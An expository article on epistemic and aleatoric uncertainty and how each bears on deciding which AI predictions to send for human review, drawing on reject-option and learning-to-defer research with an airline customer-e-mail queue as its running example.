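# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty: Which Should Trigger Human Review

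## Two kinds of uncertainty and a limited supply of reviewers

Many AI systems handle most cases alone and send the rest to a person. Sending a case to a person is called *escalation* (technical papers also call it deferral), and the number or share of cases that people can examine is the *review budget*. For example, an airline that uses such a system might receive about 10,000 customer e-mails a day, of which its staff have time to read 500. Normally, the system computes an uncertainty score for every message and sends the staff the 500 with the highest scores.

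The practice comes from C. K. Chow's work on the "reject option", which lets a classifier give no answer. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) give a general form of the rule, in which the model abstains when its expected loss on an input exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. When the review budget is fixed, the number of reviewers sets the cutoff instead, but inputs are still ranked by expected loss.

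Such a score measures how uncertain a prediction is, but not why. An experienced agent will be able to settle some of the 500 messages in a minute each. Others will leave the agent as unsure as the system was, and the time spent reviewing them will be wasted.

Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* (from the Greek word for knowledge) comes from missing knowledge, and more information could reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* (from the Latin word for dice) remains for a given input even with full knowledge of the process that produces the outcomes. The usual score measures *total uncertainty*, the overall spread of the model's prediction, which combines both kinds.

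### What an uncertainty score measures

A model that sorts messages into "refund" and "no refund" need not return a bare answer. Most models can return a *predicted probability* for each possible outcome, a number between 0 and 1, with all the numbers adding up to 1. *Entropy* turns these numbers into one measure of spread:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and p(y) is the predicted probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two outcomes at 50% each have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A split of 90% to 10% has 0.47 bits, and a prediction of 100% for one outcome has zero. The maximum rises with the number of outcomes, so four equally likely answers have two bits. A simpler score is one minus the highest probability, which ranks cases in the same order as entropy when there are only two outcomes.

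Both scores depend on the model's own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs misclassified by EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, which assigned 83% to "typewriter keyboard" for one and 88% to "stone wall" for the other. Errors like these would be well down a queue sorted by entropy, and reviewers who can check only a few cases would probably never reach them.

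### Two coins with the same prediction

Suppose we want the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin. If we know the coin is fair, the answer is 50%. If the coin could have any bias, and we have no reason to favour heads over tails, the answer is also 50%. Both predictions have an entropy of one bit, so a review queue ranked by entropy would give the two coins the same priority.

Past tosses are evidence about the next toss of the second coin, but not of the fair coin. If every bias from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely at the start for the second coin, Bayes' rule gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability of heads on the next toss after h heads in n tosses.

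| Tosses so far | Fair coin: chance of heads, entropy | Coin of unknown bias: chance of heads, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 1 bit | 50%, 1 bit |
| 1 head in 1 toss | 50%, 1 bit | 67%, 0.92 bits |
| 8 heads in 10 tosses | 50%, 1 bit | 75%, 0.81 bits |
| 80 heads in 100 tosses | 50%, 1 bit | 79%, 0.73 bits |

Someone who learned the second coin's exact bias would still face about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on the next toss, averaged over all the biases that the uniform belief allows. So of the initial one bit, roughly 0.28 bits were epistemic and 0.72 aleatoric, whereas the fair coin's one bit was all aleatoric.

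People treat the two situations differently. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) discusses a well-known pair of bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people strongly prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to guess, even though they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second.

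Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that a model that weighs many hypotheses about a coin and averages their predictions arrives at 1/2 for both coins. Averaging discards how much the hypotheses differed, so neither entropy nor any other function of the averaged prediction can tell the coins apart. To separate them, a system has to keep more information, such as the individual predictions of several models.

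### When the difference matters

For many decisions, the kind of uncertainty doesn't matter. Someone who must make an immediate bet on a single coin toss faces the same odds whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, in which a panel reviewed guidance on estimating earthquake hazard, argues that a rational person should bet the same way before a coin is flipped, when all the uncertainty is aleatoric, and after it has landed out of sight, when all the uncertainty is epistemic.

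Before the coin is flipped, there is nobody worth asking how it will land, but afterwards somebody may have looked. Even young children seem to treat the two moments differently. Fox and Ulkumen describe an experiment in which Robinson and colleagues (2006) asked children aged four to six to predict whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag that held both. The children answered by placing trays under coloured doors. Before the draw, most of them put one tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn the block and kept it hidden, most put a tray under only one door, although they had no more information than before.

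Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide immediately. They add that the agent can often refuse or delay the decision, or first do something to reduce its uncertainty. Escalating to a human reviewer is one of these options. An airline that pays someone to read a message is paying for information, so it benefits from knowing beforehand whether the review can provide any.

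### Three e-mails at fifty per cent

Imagine three messages at the top of the airline's queue, each with two possible answers and a predicted probability of 50% for both.

In the first, a passenger asks whether a ticket allows a free change of date. The airline introduced the ticket's fare class last week, and the model's training data contain no example of it. The uncertainty comes from *missing knowledge*. A rule exists, and an agent who has read it can answer in a minute. If someone then adds the rule to the system, the same answer can be used for every later message about that fare. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the similar example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person can be as unsure about this as about a coin flip, but can find the answer (head) in a dictionary.

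Missing knowledge is sometimes harder to obtain. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives the example of a river whose width has been measured at only five points over a few kilometres. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty about the widths in between, but each takes time and money, and at some point it is better to stop measuring and work with a probability distribution. A reviewer who had only the same five measurements could do little to reduce the uncertainty.

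In the second e-mail, a customer with two bookings writes "Please cancel my flight". This is *input ambiguity*, where an instruction or question has several reasonable readings or lacks needed details. Knowing every fare rule would not reveal which flight the customer meant. From the message alone, a human agent would have to guess, just as the system would. The agent could write back to ask, but the system could have done that itself without using a reviewer's time.

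Other kinds of incomplete input behave similarly. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes an inspection camera for which a speck of dust and an impurity in the material look the same from its angle. More labelled images will not help the model, but a reviewer can resolve the uncertainty by picking up the part and turning it. Henning counts this uncertainty as aleatoric because the image does not determine the answer, so a rule that escalates epistemic cases and holds back aleatoric ones would not send this case to a reviewer.

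The third message comes from a standby passenger who wants to know whether there will be a seat on tomorrow's early flight. In the airline's records, half of such passengers got one. The outcome depends on who oversleeps and who misses a connection, which for today's purposes is *irreducible noise*. An agent who reads the message can confirm the 50% figure but cannot improve on it. There may still be a reason to involve the agent, because a person can judge the stakes even when the probability stays the same. Somebody has to decide whether the airline should hold a hotel room for the passenger, and that depends on the consequences of each outcome. Henning gives the example of a one-in-five risk of rain, which may matter a great deal to a couple marrying outdoors and hardly at all to someone going for a stroll.

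The entropy is one bit for each of the three messages. An agent with the rule book can help with the first and the sender can help with the second, but nobody can change the odds in the third today.

### From earthquakes to neural networks

The two notions are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen find both in the work of Blaise Pascal. He worked with Pierre de Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and soon afterwards treated belief in God as a wager on a claim that is either true or false.

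Analysts of earthquake hazard have used the distinction widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, a conference abstract that also notes continuing confusion about how to apply it. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, Hora (1996) examined how to obtain probabilities from experts about quantities that nobody can measure precisely, with hazardous-waste disposal as the main example. According to Hora, the goals of the risk assessment determine which class each uncertainty belongs in and guide the choice of questions for the experts.

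In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller foresees a way to reduce it, through more data or a better model, and aleatory (the engineers' usual spelling) if not. The labels then show where further effort could reduce uncertainty, which an airline with 500 readings a day would also like to know. This definition makes the label depend on the modeller, and researchers still dispute where to draw the line.

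Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to spread them. Kendall and Gal trained neural networks to label every pixel of street scenes and to judge depth from images, and they estimated the two uncertainties separately. The aleatoric estimate rose along object outlines and for distant objects. The epistemic estimate rose on pixels that were hard to interpret, and it was the only one to rise in one case where the network missed a footpath.

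Kendall and Gal also observed that a large training set removes most of the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric part. They warned that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike anything in the training data. If this holds for the airline's system, a queue sorted by total uncertainty will contain mostly messages for which more data of the same kind would not help, with the few unfamiliar ones scattered among them.

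Research on active learning gives some evidence that it is useful to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In active learning, a system selects examples for people to label and then retrains on the labels. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) in which selecting examples by epistemic uncertainty worked better than selecting them at random or by entropy. Labels for examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. However, these results concern how much a model improves after retraining. An airline agent has to improve the decision on the current message, which a person may do without teaching the model anything, as with Henning's speck of dust.

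### Two questions for a review queue

Limited review capacity therefore raises two questions. The first is which kind of uncertainty makes review useful, meaning that a person's answer can be expected to improve the decision enough to justify the review. The second is whether a system can detect that uncertainty before anyone has looked at the case.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use the two terms for more quantities than two terms can distinguish, and that popular estimates of reducible uncertainty can be highly inaccurate. The airline could therefore choose the right kind of uncertainty and still send the wrong 500 messages to its staff, because the system estimates it badly.

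## When asking a human reduces the expected loss

Asking a person about a case is worthwhile when the expected loss after asking, plus the cost of the review, is lower than the expected loss of letting the model act alone. *Loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Under *0/1 loss*, the simplest kind, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer.

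### Chow's rule and its fixed cost

Chow's rule for the reject option does not model the reviewer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) assumes that declining to answer always incurs the same loss, c. If answering an input x has an expected loss r(x), the system should decline whenever r(x) is at least c. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule in this form for any loss function.

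Under 0/1 loss, r(x) is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out the case of two possible answers, where the system declines to answer when the probability of either one is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure, and its decision is the same at 81% as at 99%.

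Chow also showed that the share of cases rejected at each threshold determines the error rate, because r(x) is the chance of error on a single case and its average over many cases is the overall error rate. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in a paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), used this relation to estimate error rates from unlabelled samples. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate r(x).

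This theory does not cover what happens to a case after the system declines it. Chow's earlier work was on character recognition, where a clerk could presumably read most of the rejected characters, so a constant loss for each rejection may have been a fair approximation. It suits the airline less well, because Chow's rule assigns the same loss c to declining the fare question, which an agent can settle, and the standby question, which no agent can.

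### Comparing the model with the reviewer

*Learning to defer* is the branch of machine learning that includes the reviewer's performance in the rule for handing over cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces the fixed penalty for declining with the expert's loss on the same input. If that loss is constant, the problem reduces to Chow's. Under 0/1 loss, when reviews add no loss of their own, the best policy is to hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's most likely answer.

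Reviews are rarely free, and losses are not always 0 or 1. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state the rule for any loss and a cost c per review. It follows from comparing two totals. If the system acts alone on input x, the expected loss is L_model(x). If it asks, the expected loss is L_reviewer(x) + c. The *gain from review* is the difference:

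G(x) = L_model(x) − L_reviewer(x) − c

The system should ask a human when G(x) is positive. Under 0/1 loss, G(x) is the reviewer's chance of being right, minus the model's chance of being right, minus c.

The airline has a fixed number of reviews instead of a price per review. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) show that under mild conditions every limit on the share of deferred cases corresponds to some cost c, and that the same rule is optimal for both versions of the problem. The airline should therefore rank its 10,000 messages by gain and have agents review them from the top, stopping after 500 or earlier if the gain reaches zero. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that sending a case the wrong way raises the expected loss by exactly the size of that case's gain or loss, so mistakes about borderline cases do little harm.

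Decision theorists have studied a closely related quantity, the *value of information*, which is how much the lowest achievable expected loss falls when a decision-maker learns something new. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments by how much they reduce expected loss. Dennis Lindley then measured the informativeness of an experiment by mutual information, and Morris DeGroot extended the idea to arbitrary loss functions.

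Unlike the value of information, the gain from review can be negative. Free information can't make a rational decision-maker expect to do worse, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. In learning to defer, the reviewer's answer replaces the model's, so even a free review increases the expected loss if the reviewer knows less than the model. The airline could avoid this by letting the system weigh the agent's answer against its own, but that would require a good estimate of how reliable the agent is.

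The same comparison applies to AI agents that work on tasks in many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use the term "intervention advantage" for the gain in utility from intervening now instead of letting the agent continue. They argue that this gain matters more to the decision to intervene than the probability of failure, since a person may be unable to rescue a task that is very likely to fail. They note that researchers don't yet have a standard way to estimate it.

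### Learning the gain from past cases

G(x) depends on two probabilities that are unknown before the human is asked. Mozannar and Sontag learn how they compare from records that contain the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. The training loss rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" on the examples that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the optimal rule.

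The same paper also gives an example in which training the classifier first and adding the deferral rule later is a mistake. The data come from two groups, and the classifier can only draw straight boundaries. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information that the classifier lacks. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably separate the classes in neither. If the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, the larger group can go to the expert and the classifier can learn a good boundary for the smaller one. Anyone who can still retrain the model therefore has some control over L_model.

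Where retraining is too expensive, Jitkrittum and colleagues keep the existing model and train a second, smaller one to predict how much better the next decision-maker would do on each input. In their work, that decision-maker is a larger model, which they can run on as many training examples as they like. This is harder for an airline that refers messages to human agents, because it learns whether the agents are right only on the messages they read, and only if the correct answer becomes known afterwards.

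### Conditional regret

Without records of reviewers' answers, a system can at least ask how much of its own expected loss comes from missing knowledge. Franc and Paplham build a reject rule on this quantity. Their model has learned from limited training data, so it considers many sets of outcome probabilities possible and doesn't know which is the true one. They write θ for the true one and define three amounts for each input:

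- T, the total uncertainty, is the expected loss of the model's answer, given what the model has learned so far.
- A, the aleatoric uncertainty, is the expected loss that would remain if the model learned θ before answering.
- E, the epistemic uncertainty, is the difference, so that T = A + E.

The epistemic uncertainty E, also called the *conditional regret*, is the extra loss expected on an input because the model lacks the true outcome probabilities, θ. Regret is the loss of the model's answer minus the loss of the answer that a predictor with θ would have given, and E is the average regret over every possibility to which the model still assigns probability. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) reaches the same definition by treating epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in loss from learning θ, which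 makes E a value of information.

Franc and Paplham then consider a predictor whose loss is its regret when it answers and a fixed value δ when it abstains. They prove that the best such predictor gives the usual Bayesian answer when E is at most δ and abstains when E is larger.

The proof starts with any fixed policy for when to answer. The regret subtracts the informed predictor's loss, which doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so minimising regret is the same as minimising ordinary expected loss. The Bayesian prediction therefore minimises both. With this prediction, answering on an input adds E to the expected regret and abstaining adds δ, so the predictor should choose the option that adds less. The argument is the same as Chow's, with E in place of r(x).

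Their running example shows how much this substitution can change. The task is to predict a number y from a number x, where y is given by the line 0.5x + 1 plus noise with variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². The noise is weakest at x = −8 and grows with distance from there. The ten training examples have x drawn from a standard normal distribution, so most lie between −2 and 2. Under squared loss, T is the variance of the prediction, A is the variance of the noise, and E is the variance that comes from not knowing the line exactly.

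At x = 0, in the middle of the training data, the noise variance is 2.66. With ten typical training examples and only weak prior assumptions about the line, the epistemic uncertainty E is about 0.3. The model's prediction will typically be off by 1.7, but someone who knew the true line would still be off by 1.6. Franc and Paplham compare a predictor that abstains when the total uncertainty T exceeds 2 with one that abstains when E exceeds 1. Because the noise variance alone exceeds 2 for every x above about −1.1, the predictor that uses T abstains on roughly 87% of inputs drawn like the training data, including those near x = 0, where the predictor that uses E answers. At x = −10 there is hardly any noise, but E is large because there is no training data nearby. The predictor that uses E therefore abstains, although a system given the true line could answer safely.

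In a simulation with cubic curves instead of straight lines, repeated 3,000 times, the epistemic rule had the lowest regret on the answered cases at every training-set size. This was expected, because the rule minimises regret and the simulation was simple enough to compute E exactly. The effect of the amount of data on the difference between the rules is more informative. With few examples, most of the total uncertainty was epistemic, so the two rules did almost equally well. As the training set grew, E shrank, and the total-uncertainty rule came to behave like a rule based only on noise.

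### The loss function decides what counts as uncertainty

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the task is to report probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome (*cross-entropy loss*). Two people making different decisions may therefore need different measures of uncertainty for the same prediction.

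Franc and Paplham give the epistemic part for each loss. Under cross-entropy it is the mutual information between the outcome and θ, the expected fall in uncertainty about the outcome when θ becomes known. Under 0/1 loss it is

E = (average over θ of the highest probability given θ) − (highest probability in the averaged prediction)

Mutual information can be positive even when a review would not reduce the expected loss. Suppose a model considers two hypotheses about a refund request equally likely. The customer qualifies with probability 60% under one and 90% under the other, so the averaged prediction is 75%. The mutual information is about 0.09 bits, because learning which hypothesis is right would sharpen the forecast on average. But "refund" is the best answer under both hypotheses, so learning this would never change the decision, and E, the expected reduction in loss, is zero under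 0/1 loss.

If the hypotheses give 30% and 90% instead, the averaged prediction is 60% and the model still answers "refund", but learning that the first hypothesis is true would now reverse the answer. T is 0.4, A is 0.2 (the average of a 30% and a 10% chance of error), and E is 0.2. This second kind of disagreement matters to an airline choosing between two actions, but a queue sorted by mutual information mixes it with disagreement that wouldn't change the answer.

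Before the first toss of the coin of unknown bias, the expected 0/1 loss T is 0.5. Someone who knew the bias would guess the likelier side and be wrong a quarter of the time on average, so knowing the bias would reduce the expected loss by E = 0.25. For the fair coin, T is also 0.5, but E is zero because the bias is already known.

All of these are expectations under the model's own probabilities. When a model is confidently wrong, as EfficientNet was about the two photographs, T and therefore E will be small even though L_model, the true expected loss, is large.

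### How the reviewer changes the gain

Franc and Paplham's theorem doesn't mention a human reviewer, but it has a natural reading in terms of one. Suppose the model's beliefs are accurate, so that L_model equals T, and that the reviewer knows the true outcome probabilities and nothing more. The reviewer's expected loss is then A, and the gain from review is

G = T − A − c = E − c

For this reviewer, epistemic uncertainty is exactly the right signal, and δ is the loss that asking adds. An expert on standby statistics who sees the same records as the airline's system comes close to being such a reviewer.

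Real reviewers differ from this ideal in two ways, and each adds a term:

G = E + V − M − c

V is the loss that the reviewer's additional information could prevent, and M is the loss that the reviewer's mistakes and gaps in knowledge add.

V arises because A is defined relative to the model's input. Under 0/1 loss, A corresponds to the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any predictor can achieve from that input. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert may know things the classifier doesn't, and can therefore outperform the best possible classifier. The inspector who picks up a part and turns it is such an expert. Mozannar and Sontag mention privacy as another source of the difference, when staff are allowed to see records that the model isn't. In these cases, the gain can be large even when E is zero. The model can't calculate V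 from its own probabilities, because V depends on facts outside its input.

M can be large enough that asking a human increases the expected loss. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If a model correctly cleared 75% of the healthy cases and the review cost were 0.05, asking a radiologist about these cases would have a gain of about 0.03 in the early morning and about −0.08 in the late morning, even with the same images and the same model uncertainty. Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule use the expert's recent record, so that the system sends fewer cases to someone who has begun to make mistakes.

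### Three messages and one review

The airline's three e-mails, with slightly different probabilities, show how these terms affect a queue. This example assumes 0/1 loss and a loss of 0.05 per review, so the airline would accept 20 reviews to prevent one wrong answer.

The standby passenger's chance of a seat is still a known 50%. On the fare question, the model assigns a 60% probability to the correct answer, and an agent who knows the fares gets such questions right 95% of the time. For the unclear cancellation, the model assigns 55% to one booking and 45% to the other, but this time the system can ask the customer, who can say with certainty which one to cancel.

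| Message | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Entropy | T | E | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby seat | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Fare rule | 60% | 95% | 0.97 bits | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which flight to cancel | 55% | 100% | 0.99 bits | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 |

For the standby seat, the expected loss is 0.50 whether the model or the reviewer decides, so asking only adds its cost of 0.05. For the fare rule, asking lowers the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.05, a net reduction of 0.30 after the cost of asking. For the cancellation, it lowers the expected loss from 0.45 to zero, a net reduction of 0.40.

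Ranking by entropy, which measures total uncertainty, puts the standby message first. If the airline has time for only one review, it goes to the one message where review is useless. The entropies are so close that a small change in the probabilities could reorder the other two messages, but no two-answer case can rank above an even split. A system that often receives evenly split cases will therefore keep putting them at the top of the queue. If 500 standby messages like this one arrived on the same day, they would use up all 500 of the airline's reviews and prevent no errors. The same 500 reviews would prevent about 175 errors on fare questions, or 225 on unclear cancellations.

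Epistemic uncertainty does better and puts the fare question first. But it is zero for both the cancellation and the standby seat, because even if the model knew exactly how often customers mean each flight, it would still have a 45% chance of error on the cancellation message. The whole gain from asking about the cancellation comes from V, the customer's knowledge of what they meant. Whether to call such uncertainty aleatoric depends on whom the system can ask. If it asked an agent, who would also have to guess, the gain would drop from 0.40 to −0.05.

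Sending the fare question to an agent reduces the expected loss only if the agent gets more than 65% of such questions right, because the gain is the agent's accuracy minus 0.65. This is true even though all of the model's uncertainty about the question is epistemic.

Soen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of deferral. They argue that cases are worth handing over when they are "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert", and that the spread of outcomes under the true probabilities is not enough to decide whether to defer.

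### When total uncertainty is the right signal

If reviewers are nearly perfect on every case, L_reviewer is close to zero and the gain is about T − c. Chow's rule is then correct, and the reason for the model's uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove slightly more generally that ranking cases by the model's true chance of being right is optimal if the next decision-maker has the same error rate on every input, even a high one. For example, a reviewer who gets 10% of answers wrong on every kind of message reduces each gain by 0.10 and leaves the order unchanged. The ranking is still optimal when the reviewer's error rate varies, as long as ranking cases by how much more likely the model is to err than the reviewer gives the same order.

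This condition rules out review when the reviewer cannot resolve the noise either. An agent who is right about fares 95% of the time cannot be that accurate about standby seats. Jitkrittum and colleagues list noisy labels among the situations in which deferral by confidence fails. On such inputs the model and the reviewer both perform at chance, so review adds expense without improving accuracy. They also list specialists. A reviewer who is excellent on some inputs and poor on others should get only the first kind, however unsure the model is about the rest.

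Evaluations of uncertainty scores often assume that reviewers are perfect, without testing that assumption. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) counts how many of a model's errors fall within a fixed review budget, and acknowledges that this treats every reviewed error as corrected. When Maganti and Gowda simulated imperfect reviewers, the ranking of the methods sometimes changed.

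Total uncertainty is also the right signal when the system has a safe alternative to acting and needs no better answer. Suppose the airline's system can cancel a suspicious booking immediately or leave it for the routine check at the airport, and that leaving it carries a loss of 0.2, where a wrong decision carries a loss of 1. If the chance of fraud is 50% and nobody can find out more tonight, T is 0.5, and holding back reduces the expected loss by 0.3. E is zero, so the epistemic rule would let the system go ahead despite a 50% chance of being wrong. Franc and Paplham's predictor accepts noisy inputs by design, as long as a fully informed predictor would do no better. That is sensible if somebody must answer in any case, but dangerous if the system could do nothing instead.

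A system that can act, hold back or ask a person should compare the expected losses of all three options, which are L_model for acting, a fixed loss for holding back, and L_reviewer + c for asking. If the loss for holding back is 0.2, the three losses for standby cases are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.55, so the system should hold back. For the fare question they are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so it should ask.

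## Why "reducible" depends on who is asked

Of the airline's three messages, the unclear cancellation gained most from asking. But the usual definition makes all of its uncertainty aleatoric, which many people take to mean "irreducible". The meaning of "reducible" depends on who may reduce the uncertainty and by what means. Researchers have made different choices about this, mostly without a human reviewer in mind.

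### Competing definitions

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, set out seven definitions that researchers use. Four of them define epistemic uncertainty:

- the number of models that a learner still considers plausible
- how much the plausible models disagree about the outcome, which mutual information measures
- how far an input lies from the training data
- whatever remains of the total uncertainty after subtracting the aleatoric part.

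Two define aleatoric uncertainty:

- the risk that the best model of a chosen type would still have with unlimited data
- the variance of the true outcome for a given input, leaving out any error that arises because the model is too simple.

The last definition covers both terms. It treats them as labels with which practitioners tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Kirchhof and colleagues show with a small example that these definitions can contradict each other. A learner has to estimate the probability of an event and has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, such as when a trick coin has either two heads or two tails. If both possibilities are equally likely, the averaged prediction is 50%, and learning which is true would settle the outcome. The mutual information is therefore one bit, the maximum for two outcomes. But if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the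 number of plausible models, it is close to zero, because only two remain out of infinitely many.

Wimmer and colleagues proposed axioms in 2023 under which epistemic uncertainty would instead be greatest for a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. This describes a learner facing the coin of unknown bias, whose mutual information is only 0.28 bits, so the two definitions rank the two coins in opposite orders. If epistemic uncertainty means distance from the training data, we can't rank the coins without knowing how many similar cases the learner has seen.

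Ranking by disagreement is more useful for a review queue here. A new fare class either allows free changes or does not, and a reviewer can find out which by checking the rule book. Learning the other coin's exact bias would resolve much less of the uncertainty.

### A straight line through curved data

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose that y is exactly x², with no noise, and that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The best straight-line fit is flat, at a height of 1/3, with a mean squared error of about 0.09. More data would not lower this error, because a straight line cannot follow the curve. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a similar example and call the leftover error *model bias*.

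Those who define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk of the best model of the chosen type must call the 0.09 aleatoric. Some of them also require epistemic uncertainty to vanish as the sample grows without limit, which model bias does not do. If aleatoric uncertainty is instead the variance of the true outcome at each x, it is zero in this example, and the whole 0.09 is epistemic. In support of this reading, Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that switching to a stronger type of model can also reduce uncertainty.

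Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, measured the effect in a simulation with known true probabilities, where the task was to separate two classes divided by a curved boundary. A model limited to a straight boundary remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it received. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units were also too uncertain, even after 20,000 training examples, but wider networks removed the excess uncertainty. Anyone who had tested only the effect of more data would have mistaken that excess for noise.

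More data could also increase uncertainty. A flexible network was over-confident when trained on few examples, and further examples made it less certain while bringing its predictions closer to the truth. Alamri and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as data, computation or a richer type of model. A human reviewer is another such resource, and may be a good one for model bias, since an agent who reads a message is not limited to straight boundaries.

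### More data or different data

"More data" can mean more examples from the same source or data from a new one. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The question concerns another region, where the label equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training examples carry no information about this bit, so one bit of uncertainty remains however many of them the learner collects. A single observation from the other region would remove that uncertainty. All of it is mutual information, so the standard measure counts it as epistemic. But the standard definition requires epistemic uncertainty to shrink with more training data, and here it never does. Young uses this case to prove that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure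 and the definition.

The airline's new fare class resembles Young's case, because past messages about other fares contain no information about its rules. If one answered message in 10,000 reveals the rule, there is a 61% chance that none of the next 5,000 will, whereas an agent can open the rule book now. Young argues that a system reporting a single epistemic number does not distinguish between two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. The wrong choice can waste money and also do slight harm. In one of Young's simulations, the epistemic measure rose by about a quarter as the number of ordinary examples grew from 2 to 32.

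### What a follow-up question changes

A chatbot can change its own input by asking a question. If a customer with two bookings writes "Please cancel my flight," the request could refer to either one. Adding the customer's reply to a follow-up question leaves only one possible booking.

Kirchhof and colleagues show that two descriptions fit these facts equally well. In the first, each text has its own uncertainty, which is irreducible given that text, and the follow-up merely replaced one text with another, so the uncertainty about the first message was aleatoric. In the second, the system could already have obtained more information when it received the first message, so the uncertainty was reducible and therefore epistemic. They chose a conversation because the set of possible texts stays the same throughout. With a table of data, someone might object that adding a column creates a new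 problem with a different set of possible inputs.

They adapted this argument from one Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models. An uncertainty may count as epistemic until the modeller decides to stop gathering information, and then it becomes aleatory. It becomes epistemic again if the modeller thinks of something else to find out. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen conclude that the label is a subjective choice, meant to communicate which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly describes the distinction as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". Gruber and colleagues add that reducibility depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

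The airline's decision is partly about permissions and staffing. The uncertainty about the cancellation is reducible if the system may write to customers, but not if it has to act on the first message.

### Rules that skip the wrong cases

The effect of a rule such as "review only epistemic uncertainty" depends on how its developer defines "epistemic". Researchers who work on language models often class input ambiguity as aleatoric, and Kirchhof and colleagues give an underspecified question as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Under that definition, the system would handle the cancellation without human review, even though one short question to the customer would rule out a mistake.

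Ambiguity is common enough for this to matter. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, were ambiguous. Kirchhof and colleagues' own example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country.

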